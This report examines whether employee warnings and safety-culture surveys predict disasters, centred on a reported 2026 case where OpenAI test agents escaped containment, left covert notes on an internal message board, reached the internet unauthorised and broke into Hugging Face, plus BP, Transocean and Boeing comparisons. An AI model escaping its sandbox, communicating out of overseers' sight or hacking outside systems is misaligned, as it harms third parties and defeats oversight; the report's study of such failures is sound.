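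No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, although railroad and food-plant workers have their own statutes. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. In August 2026, Sayidali and two colleagues, including Koch, who founded AIWI, were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

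European employees can report to the EU's AI Office through a secure tool that opened in late 2025. The tool is useful to someone at Google DeepMind's Paris office who sees a breach of the AI Act, but less so to a researcher in San Francisco whose employer may be about to do something dangerous even though it has followed every rule.

### Why few complaints can mean two things

A lab's board might look at a low number of safety complaints and conclude that its staff are satisfied. The number of reports depends on how many employees have a concern and on how likely each of them is to report it:

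reports = employees × share with a concern × chance of reporting it.

Suppose two labs have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 20 people have a concern and all of them report it. At the second, 400 have a concern but only one in 20 dares to report it, so both boards see 20 reports.

Changes in the number of complaints over time can be just as misleading. Suppose 200 employees have concerns and a fifth of them speak up, producing 40 reports. The lab then dismisses a well-known safety researcher. The next year, 300 employees have concerns but only a tenth of them speak up, so reports fall to 30 even though more employees are worried. Conversely, a lab that earns its employees' confidence may receive more complaints even though its decisions have improved.

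AIWI wants labs to publish how often employees use internal channels and what comes of their reports. Publishing the outcomes would be valuable because employees are more likely to speak up if they can see that reports lead to changes. But the number of reports alone could mislead, since employees who are afraid to report may file as few reports as employees who have no concerns. A lab could also improve its figure by discouraging complaints.

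To interpret the count, a lab also has to measure willingness to report. It could ask employees anonymously whether they had a safety concern during the past year and, if so, whether they raised it. If 300 employees say they had a concern and 30 of them say they raised it, the reporting rate is 10%. The true rate may be lower, because people too afraid to report a concern may also be too afraid to admit it in a survey. Asking whether they would report a future concern would also cover employees who haven't had one, but people tend to overestimate their own courage.

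Leaks are another way to check whether employees trust a lab's internal channels. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press. If employees take a concern to a journalist and the lab has no internal report of it, they probably didn't trust the channel, or the lab failed to recognize their complaint as a report. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI. Some cases involve shortened safety tests, but others involve matters such as unfinished data center deals, and AIWI didn't ask the companies for their side. Each company could still count how many of its own cases had first come up internally.

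## Employee warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since published a timeline of what its staff noticed beforehand, and reporters have seen emails in which two employees warned executives about the company's testing. Together these seem to be the most detailed record of what employees knew about any serious failure at a frontier lab, so the breach is the best available test of whether employee concern comes before a failure.

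### What staff knew and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The New York Times described the emails a month later. The "message board" was part of OpenAI's internal software store where agents left notes for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| "Months before" the breach | Two employees warn by email that OpenAI is not monitoring its newest models properly during testing | The two employees and the executives who replied |
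| May 12 | An agent posts the first note on the message board | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | The software store has crashed, and responders find that an intruder has administrator control of it | Security leaders, who do not know about the board |
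| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | Whoever approved the restart |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a breach, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Nobody yet suspects OpenAI's agents |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach | Security staff, then executives |

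The public learned about the earliest signs last. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible for the breach. On August 5 it revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been leaving each other notes since May. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI disclosed this in an invited talk rather than a written report. Three weeks later OpenAI said that some of its staff had seen the agents doing this. The emails became public on September 29. There may well be earlier signs that nobody outside the company has heard about.

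### The two emails

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the Times story, reports that employees raised concerns in writing about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

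According to the Times, OpenAI executives heard the two employees' concern and overruled it, though the paper described this as ignoring them. Overruling the concern damages trust in leaders' decisions more than leaving an email unread would, because it shows how the executives weighed safety against a deadline. Reporters saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who may not have known about every precaution the company took.

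How much the emails add to the record depends on when the employees wrote them. If "months before" means at least two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, the employees had written by May 11, a day before the first note appeared on the message board, and were predicting a problem that nobody had seen. If they wrote in June, they may have been reacting to what the team had noticed in late May, and the emails would add less.

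It is also unclear which models they meant. The executives talked about a release date, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company did release. Pressure to release on time therefore doesn't fully explain the breach. But both models took the same hacking test, so a shortcut in testing one could have affected the other.

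OpenAI's own findings support the employees on the main point. Before the breach, OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software covered many training runs but not the tests from which the agents escaped. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software with hindsight while investigating the incident. An alert also helps only if someone stops the test, and on June 27 the people who investigated an alert let the test continue.

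In reply to the Times, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster.

Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. A survey that asked employees only whether they trusted the CEO would not have measured their trust in the people making these decisions.

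### Signs that did not reach the people in charge

The team saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff found it on June 27. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or how much it mattered that agents were communicating. It has not explained why nobody told them.

Fear is one possible reason, but there isn't much evidence for it. Korbak and colleagues say that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They had little reason to flatter the company, although they were contrasting its earlier culture with what came later. The team may have thought the board was a curiosity, or assumed that security already knew about it. If so, nobody was holding back a concern, and this was not employee silence in the usual sense. A survey in June could have found excellent trust in speaking up even though the information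 wasn't passed on.

The on-call staff's decision probably looks worse now than it did at the time. OpenAI was testing how well models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, so suspicious activity was to be expected. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the staff had also worked out that agents were using the board to move through the network. Doing so went beyond the agents' assignment, even in a hacking test.

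The strongest warning came from OpenAI's own systems. On July 5, security leaders learned that an intruder had administrator control of the software store. They revoked the agents' credentials, presumably because they suspected the agents, and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. The people who restarted them already knew that something was wrong, since they had just spent two days repairing the damage. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet.

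OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter public post about the incident on the same day. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the incident.

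### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires its monitoring software to cover every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The rules will cover misbehavior that employees notice as well as automated alerts.

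The new 30-minute rule might have changed what happened on June 27. The on-call staff knew the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had rated the alert as severe enough. But the rule would also have had to work in practice, and in the later failure that David Robinson described, nobody stopped the training run for hours.

These changes do less for employees like the two who sent the emails. Better escalation gets a warning to people with the power to act, but their warning had already reached those people. OpenAI could require executives to answer such warnings in writing, with reasons, and send a copy to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The directors could then see when a release date had outweighed a safety concern. OpenAI does not appear to have announced such a rule.

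### How far outsiders could look

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the two groups had three researchers and six days. The researchers couldn't read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They had no access to the research prototype that had carried out most of the attack.

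The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. Assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked was out of scope, as Greenblatt explains, and so was checking the claims in OpenAI's report. The researchers spoke with some OpenAI staff and took no payment.

Accounts differ slightly on the period the data covered. Jackson and Ford give it as June 26 to July 13, while Greenblatt says virtually all the data came from July 7 to 13. Both periods exclude what the team saw in late May, and the shorter one also excludes the June 27 decision and the discovery of the intruder on July 5.

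OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of the dates on which its staff learned something. Its account is fairly credible where it is embarrassing, because a company has little reason to invent a warning it missed. The company has more reason to omit such a warning. The emails became public because employees talked to reporters, a month after the official reports.

METR had asked for investigators to have much broader powers about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says these included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, searching the training data and interviewing staff. METR mainly wanted to know why the models misbehaved and whether the company's fixes would work. Interviews could help answer those questions, but to understand the human side, an investigator would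 also have to ask who had raised concerns, who had rejected them and why.

Government investigators may learn more. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" because the term draws attention away from managers' decisions. An inquiry that looks only at the models could explain the attack without establishing who approved the July 7 restart.

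### A specific warning and general distrust

The two employees identified a specific weakness, which an executive could have checked and fixed. General distrust is much harder to act on. If OpenAI had learned in April that 60% of its staff doubted its safety decisions, it would have known it had a problem, but not that its monitors didn't cover its hacking tests.

A company-wide survey would probably not have detected the warning either. OpenAI has roughly 10,000 employees. If everyone had rated their trust in leaders from 1 to 5, and the two employees had changed their answers from 5 to 1, the company's average would have fallen by less than 0.001. In a team of 20, the same two answers would have lowered the average by 0.4. A survey might reveal such a change only if it reported results for fairly small groups, or if it included a direct question about whether employees knew of a safety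 problem that nobody was fixing.

It isn't clear that the emails showed distrust when the employees wrote them. People who have given up on their leaders may not bother to warn them, so emailing executives suggests that the employees still had some hope the executives would listen. The employees later described the exchange to reporters without permission, which suggests that they had lost much of that hope.

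Trust can still affect whether specific warnings reach anyone. An employee who expects managers to cite the release date, as usual, is less likely to report the next gap in monitoring. Distrust might therefore make a failure more likely by reducing the number of useful warnings, even if the distrustful employees have no idea what will go wrong. This is plausible, but the Hugging Face case doesn't test it, because nobody has published a measure of trust at OpenAI from before July 2026.

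Much of the public evidence of distrust came after the breach. Robinson cited the breach when he resigned, and *Pacing the Frontier* appeared after OpenAI had disclosed it. The breach probably caused at least some of this distrust, which therefore couldn't have been an early warning of it. Jan Leike's complaint came two years earlier, but it was so general that almost any later accident would have seemed to confirm it.

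### The warnings that did not come true

The public record contains two warnings that turned out to be right, but no count of the mistaken ones. This is because reporters look for people who predicted an accident after it happens, and those people have a good reason to come forward. Nobody looks for employees who warned about a danger that never appeared.

OpenAI has not said how many written warnings about testing its executives received in the first half of 2026, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often such a warning precedes a failure. The number also affects how harshly to judge the executives for dismissing these two. They had little excuse if they received five, but the important warnings would have been much harder to recognize among 500, many of them contradictory.

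Counting correct warnings would be difficult because a warning can be correct even if no failure follows. If an employee reports a faulty safeguard and the lab repairs it, the warning could be miscounted as a false alarm because nothing went wrong, even though this is the outcome the lab should want. For a fair count, researchers would have to separate warnings that led to a fix from those the lab rejected, then measure how often a failure followed the rejected ones.

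The same problem applies to the June 27 alert. If on-call staff saw one alert like it in a typical month, letting the test continue was a serious misjudgment. If they saw 50 a day, most of them harmless, the system was producing more alerts than people could sensibly assess, and some of the blame would shift from the responders to the managers who designed it.

Failures of this general kind were also common in 2026. In May, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed models and information. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. An employee at any of these companies who warned that spring about weak controls on testing would probably have been right eventually. Such warnings could be accurate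 and worth acting on without helping to predict which lab would have the worst accident.

### Which records would settle it

Most of the missing evidence probably exists in OpenAI's files. The most useful records would be:

- The two employees' emails and the executives' replies, with dates, the models concerned and any changes that followed. These would show whether the employees predicted the problem or were reacting to it.
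- The messages that the late-May team sent after seeing the board, and to whom. If the team sent a clear warning that somebody ignored, OpenAI had a different problem than if the team told no one.
- The log of security alerts from May to July, including how often staff stopped a test. This would show whether the June 27 decision was unusual.
- The record of who approved the July 7 restart, what they knew and whether anyone objected.
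- Every written concern about testing or security from the first half of 2026, with what the company did about it. This should include complaints that the testing was too cautious.
- Any staff surveys from before July, broken down by team. A fall in trust among the people running the tests would be the first direct evidence that distrust came before the breach.

People assessing the written concerns should not know which ones preceded a failure. They could rate how specific and serious each concern was using only information available on the day the employee wrote it. Otherwise, hindsight will make the two emails seem more obviously right than they were.

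A list of failures, including those nobody had warned about, would also be needed. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents under a new framework for reporting misaligned behavior. These could begin such a list. But according to Fortune (2026), two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the breach whether it knew of similar cases, and one says it refused to answer. The EU's AI Office may eventually have a fuller list, because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

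Even a complete file from OpenAI would cover only one company. Comparable records from Anthropic, Google and Meta would show whether their employees had raised similar concerns and whether their executives had responded differently. Prosecutors are unlikely to collect all of this, because they need the warnings that OpenAI rejected and have little use for those that proved mistaken. An independent researcher would need both kinds of warning, as well as permission to interview the on-call staff without their managers present.

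## Workforce surveys taken before disasters at BP, Transocean and Boeing

No measure of trust at OpenAI from before the Hugging Face breach is public. But workers at BP, Transocean and Boeing answered safety surveys before disasters, and the results later became public. At BP's Texas City refinery and on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon oil rig, workers described serious problems weeks before an explosion. At Boeing, 39% of the employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported possible pressure on their judgment, nearly two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

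| | BP Texas City | Deepwater Horizon | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The Telos Group, for the refinery's manager | Lloyd's Register, for the rig's owner, Transocean | Boeing |
| When | Late 2004, with a report on January 21, 2005 | March 12–16, 2010 | November 2016 |
| Who answered | 1,080 employees, plus 112 interviews | At least 40 workers on the rig | 523 employees |
| First accident | March 23, 2005 | April 20, 2010 | October 29, 2018 |
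| Time between | 61 days | 35 days | 23 months |
| Deaths | 15 | 11 | 346, in two crashes |

### Texas City and the Telos survey

The explosion at Texas City happened while workers were restarting part of the refinery. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, the excess escaped through a blowdown drum that vented into the open air, and the vapor caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traced the accident to broken instruments, poor training and understaffing, and traced those problems to budget cuts and weak oversight. Everyone who died was in or near a trailer, and BP had placed trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum.

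The refinery's manager, Don Parus, had ordered a study of its safety culture a few months earlier. Three people had died there in 2004, two of them in September, and Parus wanted the "brutal facts". The Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors.

Workers told the consultants at Telos that production and budgets came before safety. The trade magazine article *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, published by ISHN, reports that workers ranked "making money" first among management's priorities and "people" last. Many felt that investigators blamed whoever had been hurt. Others described dangerous equipment that stayed in use after they reported it, because "the unit cannot come down now". The Chemical Safety Board gives no percentages for these answers. The consultants told BP that they had never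 seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve".

The results reached people who could act on them. The refinery's leaders accepted the report, and in February two senior BP refining executives heard its main findings at a meeting in Houston. Parus also told superiors in London that most workers thought the plant was unsafe, according to ISHN's *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006). On March 17, six days before the explosion, he summarized the report for all the supervisors.

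BP did little with the survey in that time. Its refining executives had ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and Parus had won back less than half of it. At the February meeting, the refinery's managers asked for another $41 million, but for the 2006 budget. The executives considered intervening further but decided not to because the refinery's injury rate had improved. In his message summarizing the survey, Parus told supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 "may be the best ever".

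That injury rate, the company's favorite safety statistic, was misleading because it mostly counted slips, falls and similar accidents to individual workers. Process safety, the prevention of rare, large failures such as explosions, depends on different things, including inspections, alarms and maintenance. Workers seem to have understood this better than executives did. In the survey, they complained that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

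The Telos report identified understaffing, inadequate training and poor equipment, all of which contributed to the explosion, but it was less helpful about which part of the refinery would fail. The findings that the Board quotes don't mention the tower, the blowdown drum or the trailers. However, senior contractors had described many specific hazards to the consultants, and one of them may have mentioned the drum.

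A survey about workers' fears would probably have missed part of the problem. In the five years before the explosion, operators had let the liquid in the tower rise above the range of its gauge during more than three-quarters of startups, and nobody reported it. If the operators had come to see this as normal, they would have had no reason to mention it to a consultant, even if they trusted the promise of confidentiality.

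BP also had more precise warnings than the survey. Leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the repairs and other actions that its accident investigators had called for. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Managers also knew that three instruments on the tower needed repair but approved the restart anyway. The survey mainly helped explain why such problems persisted, since workers had told Telos that schedules and budgets kept taking priority.

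### BP's five refineries compared

After the explosion, BP set up a panel under James A. Baker III, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety culture at all five of its US refineries. In 2006 the panel surveyed the workforce and interviewed more than 700 people. The panel's staff interviewed hourly workers without representatives of BP or the main union present, but BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers.

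The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that trust varied widely among BP's U.S. refineries. Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a "very positive, open, and trusting environment", and the environment at Carson, in California, was generally good. BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, at Toledo in Ohio or at Whiting in Indiana, although the panel saw signs of improvement at Texas City and Whiting.

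Texas City, the refinery that exploded, was in the low-trust group, but this is weak evidence that distrust goes with disaster. The panel collected its evidence after the explosion, which would have damaged trust there even if trust had been high before. Toledo and Whiting are more informative because workers there also distrusted management, and neither refinery had suffered a comparable accident in those years.

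A refinery could have high trust and still be unsafe. The panel found apparent complacency about serious risks at all five sites, including Cherry Point, and found that people had in some cases tolerated serious departures from safe practice. A survey can show high trust when employees and managers are overlooking the same danger.

A clumsy study can also reduce trust. In 2004 an outside consultancy told workers at the Toledo refinery that safety was "No 1" when it clearly wasn't, which made them more cynical, according to The Independent's account of the panel's report.

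In 2022 a fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links that fire to Texas City, but the fire is weak evidence for the panel's findings. Sixteen years is a long time for a survey result to stay relevant, and a fatal accident striking one of the five refineries at random would hit one of the three low-trust sites 60% of the time.

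### Deepwater Horizon and the Lloyd's Register review

BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon, a rig it leased from Transocean. After what it called "a series of serious accidents and near hits", Transocean hired the risk-management firm Lloyd's Register in early 2010 to review safety culture on four of its North American rigs and at its Houston headquarters, according to Energy Voice.

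Two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16. They held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman. Transocean had 79 employees aboard on the day of the explosion, so the inspectors probably heard from about half of the company's workers on the rig during their visit. But people in a focus group can hear one another's answers, which might make them more cautious or encourage them to join in a complaint.

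*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010) disclosed the survey results in the New York Times three months after the blowout. Much of the later coverage focused on workers' fear, but Lloyd's Register also found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Workers felt able to raise a safety problem if the rig's own managers could deal with it.

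The workers were much more wary of problems that had to go to Houston. One said that the company was "always using fear tactics". Another was terrified of dropping something from a height. A barrier kept people out of the area below, so the worker's main fear was being fired. Fewer than half of those surveyed felt they could report actions that might lead to a risky situation without facing reprisals.

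A single average for "trust in management" would have hidden this difference between the rig and headquarters. The difference also matters because the two deal with different dangers. A supervisor can replace a worn harness, but taking the rig out of service for major repairs is very expensive, so headquarters would normally make that decision.

Workers did complain about major repairs. They thought the rig's equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over maintenance, and one pointed out that the rig had never been in dry dock in nine years. In the disaster, cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back oil and gas, and people on the rig misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, also failed. The workers' complaints about equipment were close to this last cause.

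The workers' complaints suggested that the rig needed maintenance, and a separate equipment assessment for Transocean identified specific parts to check. Urbina reported that the assessment found key parts of the blowout preventer had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years.

The inspectors were also less likely to learn about the cement or the pressure test. All 40 interviewees worked for Transocean, but BP and its cement contractor made important decisions about the well. The crew ran the pressure test on the day of the explosion, more than a month after the inspectors left. A survey can't detect decisions that haven't been made yet, though it can detect habits that make bad ones more likely.

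It is unclear who at Transocean had read the findings by April 20, or whether the company had acted on any of them. Five weeks may not have been long enough to write a report and get it to the right executives. According to Aubrey Daniels' *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*, Transocean said in its defense that the rig had gone seven years without an accident that made a worker miss any work. BP had relied on the same type of statistic at Texas City.

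### Boeing's survey of its own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries, but they have to judge the designs as the FAA would. Boeing's definition of "undue pressure" on them includes bullying and threats, but also giving them too little time or looking for a different representative who will approve what management wants.

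In November 2016, Boeing surveyed these employees about undue pressure, and 523 had replied by the 28th. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee (2020) printed Boeing's slides in a hearing record.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand how to report undue pressure | 97% |
| I understand what is and isn't undue pressure | 93% |
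| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting line | 24% |
| I am comfortable raising potential undue pressure with my management | 90% |
| I am confident that the process will deal with the issue | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure | 29% |

People have quoted these results selectively. At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's CEO, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized the 97%. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote, emphasized the 39% and said those employees believed they "had experienced undue pressure". But the survey question was only about situations in which they perceived *potential* undue pressure. Of those who said yes, 15%, or about 6% of all respondents,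 had met such situations several times or frequently.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 11% of respondents trusted the process to deal with a complaint but worried about what would happen to them if they made one. A company that asked only whether employees trusted its reporting system would have seen the 82% who did and missed this group. Boeing's slides also don't show how many people it invited. Even if two-thirds of them replied, the share of all those invited who perceived potential undue pressure could be anywhere from 26% to 59%.

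The FAA got more reassuring answers when it interviewed about 50 of the representatives at about the same time, between August 2016 and January 2017. According to Boeing's slides, it found no case of undue pressure that the company had failed to address. Comments in the survey suggest that the results differed partly because some representatives dealt with pressure themselves without reporting it. People may also have been less willing to admit their fears to a regulator in person.

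Boeing presented the results to the representatives and promised several changes. It planned to define undue pressure more clearly, improve training, let anyone submit a concern, and track complaints with new software. It also advised managers to consider having representatives report to someone outside the program whose designs they were approving. Most of these changes would make it easier to report pressure but would not reduce it. Respondents had complained about workload and schedules, and the slides include no plan to change either.

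The changes also came too late for the 737 MAX. Boeing expected the new rules and software in the second quarter of 2017, but the FAA certified the airplane on March 8, just over three months after the survey. Boeing therefore had less time to act than the 23 months between the survey and the first crash suggest, because reducing the pressure on the people who approved the design would have done much less good once the FAA had approved it.

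Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the airplane's nose down. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave a false reading, the software activated repeatedly while the pilots fought it. The survey did not reveal this danger. The themes Boeing drew from the comments included concerns about the 787, which had no fatal crashes in those years, and about the company's aircraft services division, but did not mention the 737 MAX.

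In June 2016, five months before the survey, some Boeing engineers raised the possibility that false sensor data could set off MCAS, and questioned whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. According to the House Transportation Committee, colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not address them adequately. The survey asked whether people felt pressure and could report it, but had no question that would have brought out these concerns. An engineer who had lost a technical argument might not have called that pressure.

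In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash, so his warning shouldn't count as a correct prediction of the accidents. It is still good evidence of how Boeing weighed schedules against safety.

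The 2017 changes also probably did not solve the problem the survey had found. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in June 2019 and March 2020 the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure. An expert panel reviewed Boeing's safety culture again in 2024.

### Who knew about the specific faults

At all three companies, someone had recorded a specific fault that the survey missed or described only vaguely. Managers at Texas City had a list of broken instruments, Transocean had an equipment assessment, and Boeing's engineers had exchanged emails about MCAS. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had similarly put a specific problem in writing.

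So a survey of general trust probably would not have shown any of these companies what was about to fail, but it could have helped them judge how seriously to take the specific warnings. An executive who knows that a gauge is broken may assume that someone will fix it before the next startup. That assumption looks much less safe if workers also say that repairs are usually postponed to keep to the schedule.

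BP's executives had both kinds of information by February 2005, at least in outline, and it didn't change their decision. The survey correctly described a culture that tended to put production first, and the executives did so again, which better measurement would not have fixed. At Boeing, however, the people who read the survey may never have heard about the MCAS emails, so connecting the two might have made a difference.

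### The surveys that nobody published

The three surveys became public because of the disasters. BP released the Telos results while investigators were examining the explosion, the Times obtained the Lloyd's Register report after the blowout, and the whistleblower went to Congress after the crashes. If Texas City had restarted the unit without trouble, the Telos report would probably still be private. Many companies must have similar unpublished reports that no disaster followed.

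Looking only at surveys that preceded disasters can make a useless survey seem predictive. Suppose 300 of 1,000 refineries, rigs and factories get a bad survey result, and ten of the 1,000 have a disaster over the next five years. If the surveys have no predictive power, about three of the ten disasters will still follow a bad result. If a bad result doubles the risk, between four and five will. Investigators who look only at the disasters would find a few bad surveys in either case, and could not tell from the number whether a bad result raises the risk.

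The probability that a disaster follows a bad result would be 1% in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In both, at least 295 of the 300 sites with bad results would have no disaster. A board should still want to know about a doubled risk of an explosion. But a report that workers were afraid before an explosion sounds like much stronger evidence than a change from 1% to 1.5%.

Some findings from rigs that had no disaster have become public by chance. Nearly 40% of the workers interviewed on the four rigs in the Lloyd's Register review said that Transocean investigated past problems strictly to assign blame, but only one of those rigs, the Deepwater Horizon, blew up. In 2009 the UK's safety regulator inspected four other Transocean rigs in the North Sea. It praised their training and communication but also found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's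 *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. None of these four had a disaster like the Deepwater Horizon's, and the inspection report attracted attention only because that disaster had made Transocean notorious.

In 2004 BP's auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units. Presumably few of those units went on to have an accident like the Texas City explosion. A warning sign found in most of a company's units may reflect a real problem that is worth fixing everywhere, but it does little to predict which unit will have the next major accident.

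The record also lacks surveys that prevented a disaster, just as it lacks employee warnings that led to a repair. If a refinery manager shut down a dangerous unit because of a report like Telos's, outsiders would probably never hear of it, though such cases would be the best argument for surveying workers.

To find out how well surveys predict accidents, researchers would have to choose the workplaces before knowing what happened to them, then count the accidents at every site, including those with good scores. They would also have to set the follow-up period in advance, because otherwise a critic could connect a survey to an accident 35 days later, 23 months later or, as at Toledo, 16 years later. Statistical studies of many workplaces come closer to meeting these conditions than three famous cases do.

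## Whether safety surveys predict accidents

Workplaces whose employees think management takes safety seriously tend to have fewer accidents afterwards. The link is modest, and most of the evidence is about everyday injuries rather than explosions or crashes. A bad survey result is a good reason to inspect a workplace more closely, but weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

### The size of the link

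Researchers usually measure the link between survey scores and accidents as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At −1, accidents would fall by the same amount for every point that scores rose, and at 0 the two would have no straight-line relationship. Researchers pool many studies in a meta-analysis to get a more reliable figure than one study can give.

In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley and colleagues found that individual workers' answers about safety climate had a correlation of only −0.14 with their own injuries, while a group's average answer had a correlation of −0.39 with the group's accidents. Whether a particular worker gets hurt depends heavily on luck, and one person's opinion of management depends partly on temperament. Averaging over a group cancels out some of both.

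Most of the pooled studies measured safety climate and accidents over the same period, so they can't show which came first. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) left out studies in which the order was unclear. It then separated studies that surveyed workers before counting injuries from those that did the reverse. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis had made a similar split but did not separate individuals from groups.

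| Meta-analysis | Who, and in what order | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Individuals and groups, survey first | 6 | −0.33 or −0.35 |
| Clarke | Individuals and groups, accidents first | 25 | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals, order mixed | 27 | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups, order mixed | 13 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups, survey first | 11 | −0.24 |
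| Beus and colleagues | Groups, injuries first | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals, injuries first | 32 | −0.16 |

Later papers quote two slightly different values for Clarke's survey-first result, but both show a stronger link when the survey came first. Beus and colleagues found a slightly weaker link when the survey came first. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Clarke's accidents-first figure included many studies of individuals, which have low correlations. Beus and colleagues found 32 such samples with injuries first and only one with the survey first.

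The most relevant correlation for a company that wants a warning is −0.24, because it comes from groups that answered the survey before the injuries happened. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, about 58% of groups with below-average scores would go on to have above-average injury rates, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That correlation is an average, and Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a given setting could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so a survey might predict injuries well in one workplace and not at all in another.

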